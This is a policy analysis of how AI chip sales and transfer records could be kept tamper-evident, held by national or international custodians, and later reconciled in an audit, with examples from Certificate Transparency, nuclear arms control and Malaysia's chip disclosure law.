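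Ayer (2021) pointed out in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that the failure did not affect web users. The system has spare logs, and Google's Chrome browser normally requires each certificate to carry timestamps from logs with at least two different operators. When 370 entries in another log became corrupted in 2022, the operator recovered the correct data from Google's copy, according to Let's Encrypt's *Oak 2022* (2022). A chip seller's private archive would have no such copy unless the law required one.

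Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* later counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Cosmic rays caused two and a security breach caused one. Most of the rest came from ordinary choices about how to store data and add entries. The operators of these logs specialize in keeping them, so a reseller with five employees would presumably do worse.

Damage to one hash would be less serious in a chip archive, because the inspector could still verify the other records. But dishonest companies could blame accidental damage for records they had altered. That excuse is believable for one mismatch in 10 million records, but not for 40 mismatches that all concern the same customer. Harmless changes can also break a proof. If new software rewrites "3 March 2028" as "2028-03-03", the hash no longer matches, so companies must keep each record exactly as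 they hashed it.

**Aging hash functions.** Fifteen years is also a long time for a hash function to remain secure. Philippe and colleagues recall that researchers made two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard. A company that could do this might prepare a true and a false record with the same hash and choose between them later. Experts had expected that break for years, so companies would probably have time to commit to their records again with a stronger function. Perry's system hashes everything with both an American and a Russian function, so a cheat would have to break both. An agreement that included China could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard, though the proofs would be twice as long.

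### Corrections and second signatures

Honest companies will find mistakes after they have published a root. If a clerk reversed two digits of a serial number in 2028 and corrected the original entry in 2029, the file would no longer match the published root, just as if someone had tampered with it. The clerk should instead leave the original entry unchanged and add a new one with the correct number, the date, the reason for the change and a reference to the original.

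Laurie and colleagues describe a consistency proof, which shows that a later tree contains the earlier one unchanged, with all new entries at the end. For 10 million records, the proof contains at most 25 hashes. But checking it requires knowing the number of entries in both trees, and TSMC would not want competitors to work out its monthly output from those numbers. TSMC could give the proofs only to inspectors, or add dummy entries to each batch to hide the real count.

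Perry's system also has a procedure for events that break the rules. In one example, a Russian train carrying a warhead should take 72 to 80 hours, but a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia cannot prove that the journey followed the rules, so it marks the entry as exceptional and explains why. The United States then accepts the explanation or refers it to a joint commission. A chip company could treat a stolen shipment the same way.

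A company can keep append-only records and still meet the duty to delete employees' names after some years if it hashes each name separately with a random value unique to that name. It can later destroy the name and the random value but keep the hash, which would preserve the proofs for the rest of the record. Without the random value, nobody could test guesses at the name against the hash.

Mistakes and lies are harder to sustain when the buyer also has to sign the sale record. A digital signature is a code that a company computes from a document with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The seller would sign a list of the chips, the buyer, the site and the date. On delivery, the buyer would check the list against the hardware and add a second signature, and both companies would commit to the signed file. The seller would then have to steal the supposed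 buyer's key to invent a sale, and a real buyer could not plausibly deny having received the chips.

Cankaya cites a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company in the chain signs both the chip's code and the handoff. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Infusing Trust Into The Supply Chain*, Tom Katsioulas, head of Archon Design Solutions, argues that passing on the chip's identifier is not enough and that each certificate must also refer to the one before it. He would let the chip designer, as the foundry's customer, set the terms, so Nvidia could ask TSMC for signed certificates by contract before any law required them.

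The chip industry already has part of what this record-keeping would need. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* describes an existing standard from the trade association SEMI for recording how dies, packages and boards fit together. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* recommends signatures and hash checks for manufacturing records, but it does not show that AI chip makers use them.

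Two signatures are of little use if the same person controls both companies, since a shell company will sign whatever its owner wants. A busy buyer may also sign for 1,000 servers without checking what was delivered. Colluding companies could sign a document in 2032 and date it 2028, but inspectors could detect this using the published roots, because the document would be missing from the 2028 archives. Someone would also have to preserve the public keys of companies that have closed so that inspectors could still check their signatures.

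### Copies, keys and who can read them

Extra copies protect a record against loss but give thieves more places to steal it from. Companies can encrypt the copies before sending them out, but must then decide who keeps the key. A threshold scheme divides the key into shares and lets a chosen number of holders rebuild it. To let any three of five holders do so, the company treats the key as the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, draws a random parabola through that point, and gives each holder a different point on the parabola. Any three of these points determine the parabola and therefore the key, while any two are consistent with every possible key, so two holders together learn nothing about it.

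To compare arrangements, assume that each holder has a 10% chance of losing what it holds during the retention period, a separate 10% chance of leaking it, and no influence on the others:

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can recover the key | Chance that a thief obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Five holders, each with the whole key | 0.001% | 41% |
| Five shares, all needed | 41% | 0.001% |
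| Five shares, any three needed | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The last arrangement is the best compromise, but only if the holders are independent, because a government that can give orders to three of them can obtain the key.

In *Threshold Sig required*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, one contributor argues that losing stored data is usually worse than disclosing it. When encrypting a file to a group, the contributor decrypts it once as a test, but notes that this doesn't work if the person encrypting has no right to decrypt. For chip records, the key holders could instead meet once a year to open a harmless test file together. Companies should use a different key for each year, so that inspectors who need one year's sales records do not unlock all fifteen years.

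*Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, by Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues, proposes encryption that can be unlocked only when preset conditions hold and that leaves a public trace when someone unlocks it. Companies would learn from the trace if a government had read their files before any agreement existed. The conditions would be harder to arrange, because a computer can check that three agencies have signed a request but not whether the request is lawful.

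### Proving a total without naming the customers

An inspector may need only part of a record. Perry's system hashes each field separately, so a country can reveal a warhead's location and keep the names of its handlers secret. Some information still leaks, because an entry that reveals a repair also shows that the warhead was in the same place just before it. Likewise, a chip company that revealed a repair in Ohio would show that the chip was in Ohio just before the repair.

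For totals, a company could use a Pedersen commitment, which seals a number in a form that others can add up. To seal a quantity *v*, the company picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

C = g<sup>v</sup> × h<sup>r</sup>

where *g* and *h* are public values. Multiplying several commitments adds their exponents. If a distributor sold 800, 600 and 200 H100s to three customers in Malaysia, it would publish three commitments and later reveal only the total of 1,600 and the sum of the three random numbers. Anyone could multiply the commitments and check that they match, without learning how many each customer bought. The distributor would also need to prove that no sealed quantity was negative, or it could hide 500 chips behind an invented sale of −500.

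Zero-knowledge proofs can go further by showing that hidden data satisfy a rule without disclosing anything else. In Perry's tests, a rented cloud server took about 37 minutes to prove that one warhead entry followed the treaty's rules, and checking the proof took less than 25 milliseconds. That is practical for warheads, but 100 million chip entries would take one such server about 7,000 years, or a thousand servers seven years. Much of the computation comes from the two hash functions. Perry reports that Poseidon, a hash function designed for these proofs, needs less than 1/200 as many steps as SHA-256 for a comparable task. If the total time fell by the same factor, the job would take about 35 server-years, which a large company could afford.

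Some of these methods have years of routine use behind them:

| Method | Use elsewhere | Status for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle trees with published roots | Website certificates | Proposed by Cankaya |
| Codes on individual dies | Digital chips generally | Probable at TSMC, without public confirmation |
| Countersigned transfers | Digital signatures are routine in business | Proposed |
| Encrypted copies and split keys | Protecting valuable data and keys | Available, but no law requires them |
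| Sealed declarations that a state opens in steps | Proposed for nuclear weapons | Could be adapted |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Zcash, a digital currency; a warhead prototype | No known system |
| Encryption with preset conditions | Proposed | No known system |

Certificate Transparency is the most thoroughly tested. According to Cankaya, its logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. Valenta and Valsorda (2026) have helped draft a standard that would build the Merkle tree into the certificate. The warhead prototype got as far as a demonstration to the US State Department in 2023.

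A drafter can require hash commitments now and leave the more elaborate proofs for later. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) made a similar case for warheads, since most states were unwilling to declare their inventories openly but might make cryptographic commitments to them early. A company that commits to its records in 2027 can still compute a zero-knowledge proof about them in 2033, with better software, but a commitment first made in 2033 cannot prove what the records contained in 2027.

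## Who should hold the records

An inspector can use a published hash to check whether someone has altered an archive, but only if the inspector can get the archive. That access depends on who holds the records. Companies could keep their own, or a national regulator could collect them. Allied regulators could share what they collect, or an international body could hold everything. States could also keep the data and give an international body only hashes or encrypted copies.

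A custodian needs the legal power to obtain the records and must still exist when an inspector wants them. It should keep customers' business secret and protect the archive from theft. A rival government must also believe the records the custodian provides. Published work offers little help in choosing a custodian. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, limit their survey to technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which largely determine who can hold the data. Malaysia faced all three kinds of problem in 2026.

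### The list Malaysia did not have

By March 2025 the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025). US authorities believed that chips had passed through Malaysia on their way to China, and Singapore had charged three men in a related fraud case worth $390 million. Investigators had found no evidence that the chips reached the intended data center in Malaysia.

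In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export, re-export or transship high-performance US AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The permits record only the departures that exporters declare, so officials could not use them to tell which chips had entered the country and should still be there.

On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, which include Nvidia's AI chips) they import. He said some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), he did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether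 officials would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a tenant could replace new chips with old ones and still pass a count.

Later that month Johari limited the duty to GPUs under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expected to put its data center bill before Parliament in 2027, and that the trade ministry still had no details of operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because nobody had required operators to disclose such details and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients.

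Johari also called on the seller, Nvidia, to be open about the companies that buy from it, the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET reported in *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*. On 1 December he told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of importers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Officials wanted to enter the customers in a registry and check whether the equipment later left the country.

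Most of this information already existed. Nvidia and the server makers had sales files, and the importers had invoices. Malaysian customs presumably had import declarations, but the international tariff codes for computers do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. BIS had also just begun to collect monthly reports of some sales to Malaysia, and the first should have been due on the day Johari spoke. But Malaysia has authority over the buildings and the United States over many of the sellers. If US files show that a tenant in Johor bought 2,000 chips and Malaysian inspectors find 1,400, neither government can tell from its own records that 600 are missing.

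US law allows Washington to share such a list but does not require it to. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars disclosure of information collected through export licensing and reporting unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Malaysia would probably have to wait for that decision to get the list.

### Leaving the files with companies

US gun tracing is the best-developed example of records that stay with the seller. A 1986 federal law bars ATF from making rules that would move dealers' sales records to a government facility or set up a registry of guns or their owners. When police find a gun, ATF gives the gun's serial number to the manufacturer, which names the wholesaler. The wholesaler names the dealer, and the dealer looks up the buyer. Each company must answer within 24 hours. ATF learns who bought that gun without holding a searchable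 list of gun owners.

The same procedure could work for chips inside one country. Each seller would keep its own customers' names, so a thief who broke into one reseller would get only that reseller's names. But the trace fails if any company in the chain has closed or refuses to answer. If chips pass through five companies and each company has a 95% chance of answering, an inspector will complete only about 77% of traces.

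A trace starts with a chip and ends with a buyer, so it also would not give Johari the list he wanted of all the buyers in Malaysia. To compile that list, someone would have to ask every seller that might have shipped there, and most of those sellers are outside Malaysian law. An inspector taking a baseline inventory would have the same problem in every country at once. A rival state would also have reason to doubt the sellers' answers, because their own governments could tell them what to say.

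### A national archive

Convergence Analysis proposed in 2024 that the United States collect the records itself. The president would order BIS to register high-end chips at manufacture and require reports when they change hands. US arms export law offered a precedent, because American companies already report transfers of some military goods. Convergence expected the registry to reduce smuggling to China immediately and to support later rules, such as limits on how much computing power an organization may hold. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) urged BIS to create a chip registry and inspect chips at random, also to stop diversion.

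A national regulator can compel companies within its borders, and it will outlast most resellers. Its staff could search one archive by buyer, site or serial number, and could have produced Johari's list in minutes. Its authority is weaker abroad, where even allies may resist its demands.

Money may be a bigger obstacle. Convergence called BIS severely underfunded and noted that a president usually needs Congress to approve more funding. CSIS later described the agency as still under-resourced for the job. A later president can also revoke an executive order. The US duty to report large computing clusters, which rested on an executive order, lasted less than fifteen months. A drafter should therefore create the archive by statute and give it its own budget. The Chip Security Act would at least provide a statutory basis for the record it would let Commerce keep.

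The work could also grow if data centers without AI chips have to register. Scher and Thiergart suggest that those drawing more than 1 megawatt may need to, because their owners could convert them later. They estimate that there are thousands to tens of thousands of such sites.

The archive would attract spies, and even important government databases can be breached. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. China would also have little reason to trust records kept by BIS, the agency that enforces American chip controls, because BIS could leave out the chips in a secret military data center and no outsider would know. The United States would have the same doubts about an archive kept by a Chinese ministry.

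Malaysia's planned law would create a small national archive, but the archive's contents would depend on which chips the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls. If BIS stopped controlling a chip model, Malaysian data centers could presumably stop declaring it. Chinese-made chips would never appear in the archive. Malaysia could avoid both gaps by putting its own list of chip models in the law.

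### Sharing among allies

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that a group of allied governments start by giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and logging its transfers in a registry, from factory to destruction. Next they would add chain-of-custody rules and random audits, and hold the last recorded owner responsible if a chip went missing. They would then require hardware features such as location checks. In the final phase, they would link the registry to an international AI agency and refuse advanced chips to countries that did not meet the agency's standards.

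The threat of refusal gives this group power that a single regulator lacks, because a data center that stops reporting could lose access to the next generation of chips. The group would also cover most of the supply chain, since the dominant companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Countries that only buy chips would need to take part too. CSIS recommends data-sharing agreements with authorities in hubs for diverted chips, including Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong. Under such an agreement, BIS could send Malaysia the serial numbers of chips shipped there each month, and Malaysia could reply with a list of those that had arrived. Johari has already said that US authorities can always ask Malaysia's government for confirmation, according to The Vanguard USA.

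Sharing records makes them harder to hand over later, because governments that exchange sensitive information normally forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission. If a chip went from Taiwan through Singapore to Malaysia, an international inspector might need permission from all three to see its full history. The allies could exchange entries only for chips that cross their borders, which would leave fewer copies for thieves to steal.

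China would probably not be a member of the agency. Belfield cites the hostility between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American and allied fears of Chinese espionage. Belfield's plan would let excluded countries regain access to advanced chips if they met the agency's standards. Until then, Beijing would regard the shared archive as evidence collected by its opponents.

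### An international custodian

Writers who favor an international registry often say more about what it would contain than about who would run it. Sastry and colleagues propose a ledger that auditors could check, but they do not choose an organization to keep it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes giving the registry to an international technical body and leaving enforcement largely to national governments. Inspectors would compare entries with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

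The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a technical body with a division for chip tracking. The body would answer to a council that initially consisted of the United States and China, each with a veto over the body's decisions. The veto would make a shared archive easier for both to accept, since neither could use the body against the other, but either could also block an inquiry into its own missing chips. Under the draft, the two governments would carry out their own verification in parallel, so each would need direct access to the records.

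A proposal on the forum LessWrong would give the register to an independent international non-profit. Buyers would have to confirm each sale, and companies would have to declare their real owners. Since a non-profit cannot fine anyone, each chip's maker would pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the chip's cost, and the registered owner would get the money back in five yearly installments. If a chip costs $30,000, the deposit is $1,500 and each refund is $300, so the owner of 10,000 chips would have $3 million a year at stake. An unclaimed refund would alert the non-profit that a chip might have gone missing. The refunds might lead honest owners to keep their entries current, but smugglers could treat losing them as a small business expense.

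A non-profit must also obey the courts wherever it keeps its computers. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, had a data center in the United States. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records. Newspapers revealed the program in 2006, and SWIFT later reorganized its storage to keep messages sent within Europe out of the American center.

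Treaties usually protect the archives of intergovernmental bodies from national courts and police. The IAEA has this protection. It also has decades of experience checking the nuclear material accounts that states keep and report, and it does so without taking custody of every plant's files.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for secrecy. Its annex on confidential information protects the trade secrets of the chemical companies that inspectors visit. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, classifies sensitive information and shows it only to staff who need it. Staff must store it in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility, as far as verification allows. They sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one facility may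 be kept locked up there.

Spies have targeted the OPCW despite these rules. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught and expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who were near its headquarters in The Hague with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. An international chip archive would face similar attempts from governments with far larger budgets than its own.

The main drawback is that no such body exists yet. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections. Someone else would have to keep the records in the meantime.

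### Data at home, sealed copies abroad

States can start the remaining arrangement before they agree on anything else. Each state's national archive would collect copies of companies' records, calculate one hash for the whole collection each month, and send the hash to a depositary abroad. If states later reached an agreement, each would open the records that inspectors were entitled to see, and the inspectors would check those records against the old hashes.

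The IAEA's model agreement similarly lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, provided that inspectors can return and examine it again. The agreement doesn't use hashes, which would also let inspectors confirm that nobody had changed the information between visits.

Under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments exchanged data on their forces directly, without a central custodian. They did this twice a year and also notified each other of changes, more than 25,000 times by early 2023. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the lists. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and the exchanges stopped, but Washington still had the earlier data, which it could not have read if Russia had sent only hashes.

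Chip data would be harder to exchange in this way. New START limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, but there are about 20 million AI chips, and most belong to private companies that never agreed to share business information with a foreign government.

If the depositary held only hashes, a government that wanted to hide its records could say in 2033 that a fire had destroyed them, and the depositary could not prove otherwise. To hide records that the depositary also held in encrypted form, the government would have to openly refuse to supply the key.

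It is difficult to decide who should be able to use the key to the encrypted archive. If the state must approve every decryption, it can block an audit. If other key holders can open the archive without the state, they can also do so before any agreement exists, perhaps on behalf of a rival. Governments will probably insist on a veto at first, but they could agree in advance to give it up.

Suppose the key to the archive is split into five shares, and any three can rebuild it. The state holds three, a neutral country holds one and the international body holds one. The other two holders cannot open the archive without the state. When the state ratifies an agreement, it gives one of its shares to the international body. The body and the neutral country then have three shares and can open the archive even if the state later objects. The state could still refuse to hand over the share, but everyone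 would see the refusal before relying on the agreement.

| Custodian | Legal power | Continuity | Secrecy for customers | Risk of theft | Credibility to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Weak across borders | Poor for small resellers | Good | Many small targets | Low |
| National regulator | Strong at home | Good with a statute and a budget | Depends on national law | One large target | Low |
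| Allied regulators | Strong over most of the supply chain | Depends on the alliance | Weaker, since several governments can look | Several large targets | Very low outside the alliance |
| International body | Whatever its members grant | Good once it exists | Depends on its rules | One very large target | High if rivals share control |
| States, with hashes abroad | Strong at home | Depends on each state keeping its data | Good | National archives remain targets | Moderate, since hashes reveal changes but not omissions |
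| States, with encrypted copies abroad | Strong at home | Better, because a copy survives elsewhere | Good while the key is safe | A stolen copy is useless without the key | Higher, since a refusal to open the copy is visible |

For a mandate that starts soon, the most practical choice combines several of these options. Companies would keep the originals and send encrypted copies to a national archive, which would publish hashes abroad from the first month. The archive would open a company's copy only if the company closed, a court approved it, or an agreement required it. Governments could later negotiate over storing encrypted copies abroad. This arrangement would be less useful for daily enforcement than a full registry, but the government would not gain permanent access to records on every customer, and companies would have less reason to resist.

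### Spies, customers and export controls

A central list could help a government choose targets for sabotage or a missile strike. It would add little about the largest data centers, because satellite images and building permits already show where they are. It would reveal much more about medium-sized sites in ordinary buildings, and about which sites hold the newest chips.

The LessWrong proposal would nevertheless make its register public by default, on the grounds that openness would make chips harder to hide and leave no secret records to protect. It recognizes that thieves might combine transfer records with ship and aircraft tracking to find valuable cargo, and suggests delaying publication or removing some details. Even with a delay, publishing every address seems needlessly risky. START I, New START's predecessor, offers a better compromise. Each side could publish basic data on the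 other's forces, but neither could release the coordinates or site diagrams unless both agreed.

Custodians can also divide the archive into two databases, one holding serial numbers and a random code for each site, and the other holding the addresses that match the codes. A thief who copied only the first would learn that site 4471 had 6,000 H100s but not where it was. The two databases should have different administrators, since one corrupt employee could otherwise copy both.

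Accurate information can also have political effects. Sastry and colleagues recall the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet strength put pressure on Washington to build more missiles. Better data might have eased that pressure. But they also cite research suggesting that transparency can intensify a race in some cases. A list showing that a rival has three times as many chips might have that effect.

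Customers may worry more about records leaking to competitors than about missile attacks. If a regulator's employee moved to a rival cloud company, that company could learn what its competitor was building. Sastry and colleagues raise this danger for reports of computing use, and it also applies to sales records. Secrecy agreements like the OPCW's would help, and so would limiting access. Governments would normally see only totals by country. Inspectors would see the records of a site they were about to visit and the history of a chip they had reason to question. Seeing a customer's name would require a second official's approval, and the custodian would later tell the company who had opened its files and why.

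Malaysia needs similar protections before its law takes effect. Tan told The Straits Times that the immediate priority should be a secure, confidential reporting system that identifies the affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information.

The objection that the records would serve American export controls is harder to answer, because several supporters want them to. Convergence and CNAS proposed registries to catch smuggling, and Johari wanted his list used to enforce American restrictions. A Chinese company that declared chips bought through a front company would be confessing to the purchase. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to open an archive that American prosecutors could use against Chinese firms.

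According to CSIS, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS warns that customers may turn to foreign suppliers they consider more neutral if American chips come with built-in enforcement. A sales record is less intrusive than a tracking device in a chip, but the difference may not matter to a buyer who expects the US government to read both.

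An agreement could allow the international body to use transferred records only to verify compliance, and bar it from passing them to export-control officials. Governments would also promise not to use another party's declarations to prosecute old export offenses, though BIS could still use its own files. Some smugglers would escape punishment, which the United States may find hard to accept. These limits still seem worthwhile if they lead owners to declare chips they would otherwise hide.

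### Preparing the handover

A national archive would need legal authority to send its records to a future international body. In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce might have to decide that each release was in the national interest. The retention law could settle this beforehand with a consent clause that lists the fields the archive may transfer and allows the transfer once the country joins an agreement. The clause would also limit the body to using the data for verification and specify what happens to the data if the country withdraws.

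Companies would need contract clauses that let them disclose records to a future international inspector. Malaysian data centers have promised their clients confidentiality, and an ordinary exception for disclosures required by law might not cover an inspector's request. Adding a sentence to new contracts in 2027 would be easy and would avoid renegotiating thousands of old ones in 2033, which could delay the audit. Governments that share data should also agree from the start that the recipient may pass it to a future verification body.

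Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because TSMC and many server makers keep essential records there, but China would object if Taiwan joined an agreement as a state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the precedent of IAEA inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar agreement could cover TSMC's production records.

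Even with permission to use every archive, an inspector may be unable to combine their records. Suppose a US archive lists 1,600 module serial numbers sold to a company under its registered name, and a Malaysian archive lists 200 servers under the company's trading name. The servers contain those same modules, but nobody can match the entries without the server maker's build record and a common way to identify the buyer. All archives should therefore use the same chip identifiers, model names and date format. To identify companies, they could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators in many countries already accept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that the trade association SEMI could help write the standard. Chinese companies should take part early so that inspectors don't have to convert their records later.

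A handover is also easier if the people who run the archive can stay. For years the US Department of Commerce oversaw the central registry of internet addresses under a contract with ICANN, a California non-profit. Commerce's oversight ended with the contract in 2016, but ICANN and its affiliate kept running the registry. A chip archive could have a separate office with its own staff and computers, so that governments could move it from national to international supervision without copying every file to a new system. If that is impossible, the receiving body should check a copy against the published hashes before anyone deletes the original.

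The United States and Malaysia could try a small handover of records now. BIS would choose 500 chips from recent exports to Malaysia and ask the sellers for their serial numbers. Malaysian officials would ask the data centers which of the chips had arrived. The two governments would give both lists to a third party to match. This would reveal typing errors, missing permissions and incompatible files while the employees who made the entries were still there to explain them.

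## How a later audit would use the records

A trial with 500 chips would test whether two governments can match their files. A full audit has to do the same for millions of chips, possibly while the governments suspect each other of cheating. Inspectors would work in this order:

1. They collect the archives, starting with the foundries, packagers and chip designers, whose files list the chips made.
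2. They check each archive against the hashes its owner published earlier.
3. They match each seller's entry with the buyer's.
4. They compare the resulting list of last known holders with the holdings that states have declared.
5. They visit a sample of sites and examine the chips there.
6. They trace the chips they still cannot explain.

Each state should submit its declaration before it learns which sellers' archives have survived. A government that plans to leave out 5,000 chips would then have to guess whether a distributor in Singapore still has the invoices. All states should also declare their holdings as of the same day. Otherwise, a seller reporting on 1 June and a buyer reporting on 1 July could both list the same servers.

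If a company never published a hash of its archive, inspectors can still use the archive to find leads, but they should not rely on it alone when a state disputes it. If the archive does not match its published hash, the company has to explain why, and inspectors can meanwhile use the copies of the records that its suppliers and customers kept.

Comparing sellers' records with buyers' will turn up many small discrepancies. Suppose a distributor's records show 200 servers shipped to a cloud company, but the cloud company's records show 180 received. The 20 missing servers contain 160 chips. If the carrier's delivery receipt lists 200 servers, inspectors should question the cloud company first, and if it lists 180, they should start with the distributor. Sometimes the buyer will have no records. It may have been careless or gone bankrupt, or it may never have been a real business, and inspectors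 would need company registers, leases or bank statements to find out which.

### A worked reconciliation

Cankaya treats how many chips are missing and which ones are missing as separate questions. An example with invented numbers shows how knowing which chips are missing can change the count.

Suppose companies have made 5,000,000 AI chips. States declare the location of 4,700,000 and produce documents for the destruction of another 200,000:

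5,000,000 − (4,700,000 + 200,000) = 100,000 unexplained chips

Now suppose that 50,000 of the declared chips are listed twice. This can happen innocently, for example when a leasing company and the data center that rents its servers both declare them. States have then located only 4,650,000 different chips, so the true gap is 150,000. An inspector who has only totals would still calculate 100,000, because the duplicate entries offset 50,000 missing chips. A state could also create duplicates on purpose by having two ministries declare the same site.

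If the declarations include identifiers, a computer can find every repeated number in minutes. Inspectors should then check both locations, because one entry may also refer to a real server and the other to a dummy with a copied sticker.

Identifiers also cause false alarms. If a clerk mistypes a serial number, the real chip appears to be missing and a chip that nobody made appears on the list. Inspectors can correct many of these errors by looking for missing numbers that differ by one digit, then asking the owner for a photograph or an electronic reading. In the example, the gap might change like this:

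| Step | Change | Unexplained chips |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the declared totals | | 100,000 |
| Remove second entries for the same chip | +50,000 | 150,000 |
| Remove identifiers that no maker issued | +20,000 | 170,000 |
| Correct typing errors | −18,000 | 152,000 |
| Find chips that were in transit or at repair depots | −22,000 | 130,000 |

The final gap is larger than the first, but inspectors now have an identifier and a last recorded holder for each missing chip. They also have 2,000 entries with numbers that no maker issued and that typing errors don't explain. The sites with those entries should be among the first they visit.

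Inspectors should also search later sales, repair and inventory records for the identifiers of the 200,000 chips reported destroyed. If a few chips from one recycler's certificate turn up in working servers, the certificate is weak evidence that the other chips it lists were destroyed.

Ordinary scrap could explain much of the remaining gap of 130,000 chips, if companies threw most of it away without a record. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians would remove about 22,500 of 5,000,000 chips every year, or 112,500 in five years. Makers would repair and resell some of these.

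### Choosing which chips to inspect

Inspectors cannot examine 4.7 million chips, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false and inspectors check *n* entries at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of entries are false, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. This chance hardly depends on the size of the whole list, so 300 checks work about as well for 4.7 million chips as for 100,000.

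A clean sample still leaves room for cheating, because 1% of 4.7 million is 47,000 chips. Inspectors would need to check about 14,000 entries to have the same 95% chance of catching a state that had falsified only 1,000.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every false entry they check. If convincing dummies fooled them half the time, inspectors checking a sample of 300 would have about a 78% chance of catching the cheating.

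Travel makes a random sample of chips expensive. Three hundred chips chosen at random could be at almost as many sites, so inspectors will be tempted to visit 30 sites and check ten chips at each. Suppose there are 2,000 sites of equal size, and all the false entries are at 20 of them. Inspectors who visit 30 sites at random would have only about a 26% chance of reaching at least one of those 20, however many chips they examine at each site. To get back to 95%, they would have to visit about 280 sites.

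The method fails if all the false entries are at sites inspectors cannot visit. A state might list 47,000 nonexistent chips at military bases and refuse inspectors entry to those bases. Among the sites inspectors can visit, *f* is then zero, so a sample of any size will find no false entries. The audit report should therefore state how many chips are at closed sites and not count them as verified. An agreement could allow limited access, for example by letting inspectors choose servers at a base for staff to bring to the gate.

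Inspectors also cannot find undeclared chips by sampling from a declaration, so they should draw a second sample from the sellers' archives and ask where those chips are now. At each site they should also take some chips from the racks and look them up in the records, which could reveal hardware the owner bought secretly.

The sample should also include small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They also propose that inspectors install security cameras after the first count to keep declared chips in place. Without cameras or seals, an owner could move the same servers from one inspection to the next, although inspectors would catch this from the repeated identifiers if they read them from the chips themselves.

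### Are the records complete?

The audit depends on the figure for chips made. If a foundry left a secret production run out of its records, the totals would still balance. Inspectors can check the figure against the materials, money and electricity needed to make chips. The quantities below are invented, except that Nvidia's H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and its newer B200 uses eight.

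| Check | Example | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | 100,000 wafers × 60 dies × 70–80% usable = 4.2–4.8 million dies | The usable share varies; some chips contain two dies |
| Memory | 30 million stacks would supply 6 million H100s or 3.75 million B200s | The mix of models; stockpiles; faulty stacks |
| Packaging | 5.1 million packages, less 2–4% that fail testing = 4.9–5.0 million chips | Failures after packaging; undeclared plants |
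| Company accounts | $150 billion ÷ $30,000–35,000 a chip = 4.3–5.0 million chips | Discounts; revenue that includes other equipment; sales booked in a different year |
| Customs data | Imports minus re-exports | Vague or false descriptions; no domestic sales |
| Electricity | 50 MW supplies 50,000 H100s at full power, or 71,000 at 70% | Idle chips; cooling; other computers |

Most of these errors are larger than the gap that inspectors want to explain. A 10% margin of error on an estimate of 5 million chips is 500,000 chips, nearly four times the 130,000-chip gap in the example. Averaging four such independent estimates would halve the margin to 250,000. Inspectors could therefore use the checks to detect a hidden production run of a million chips, but not to determine whether 130,000 chips are missing.

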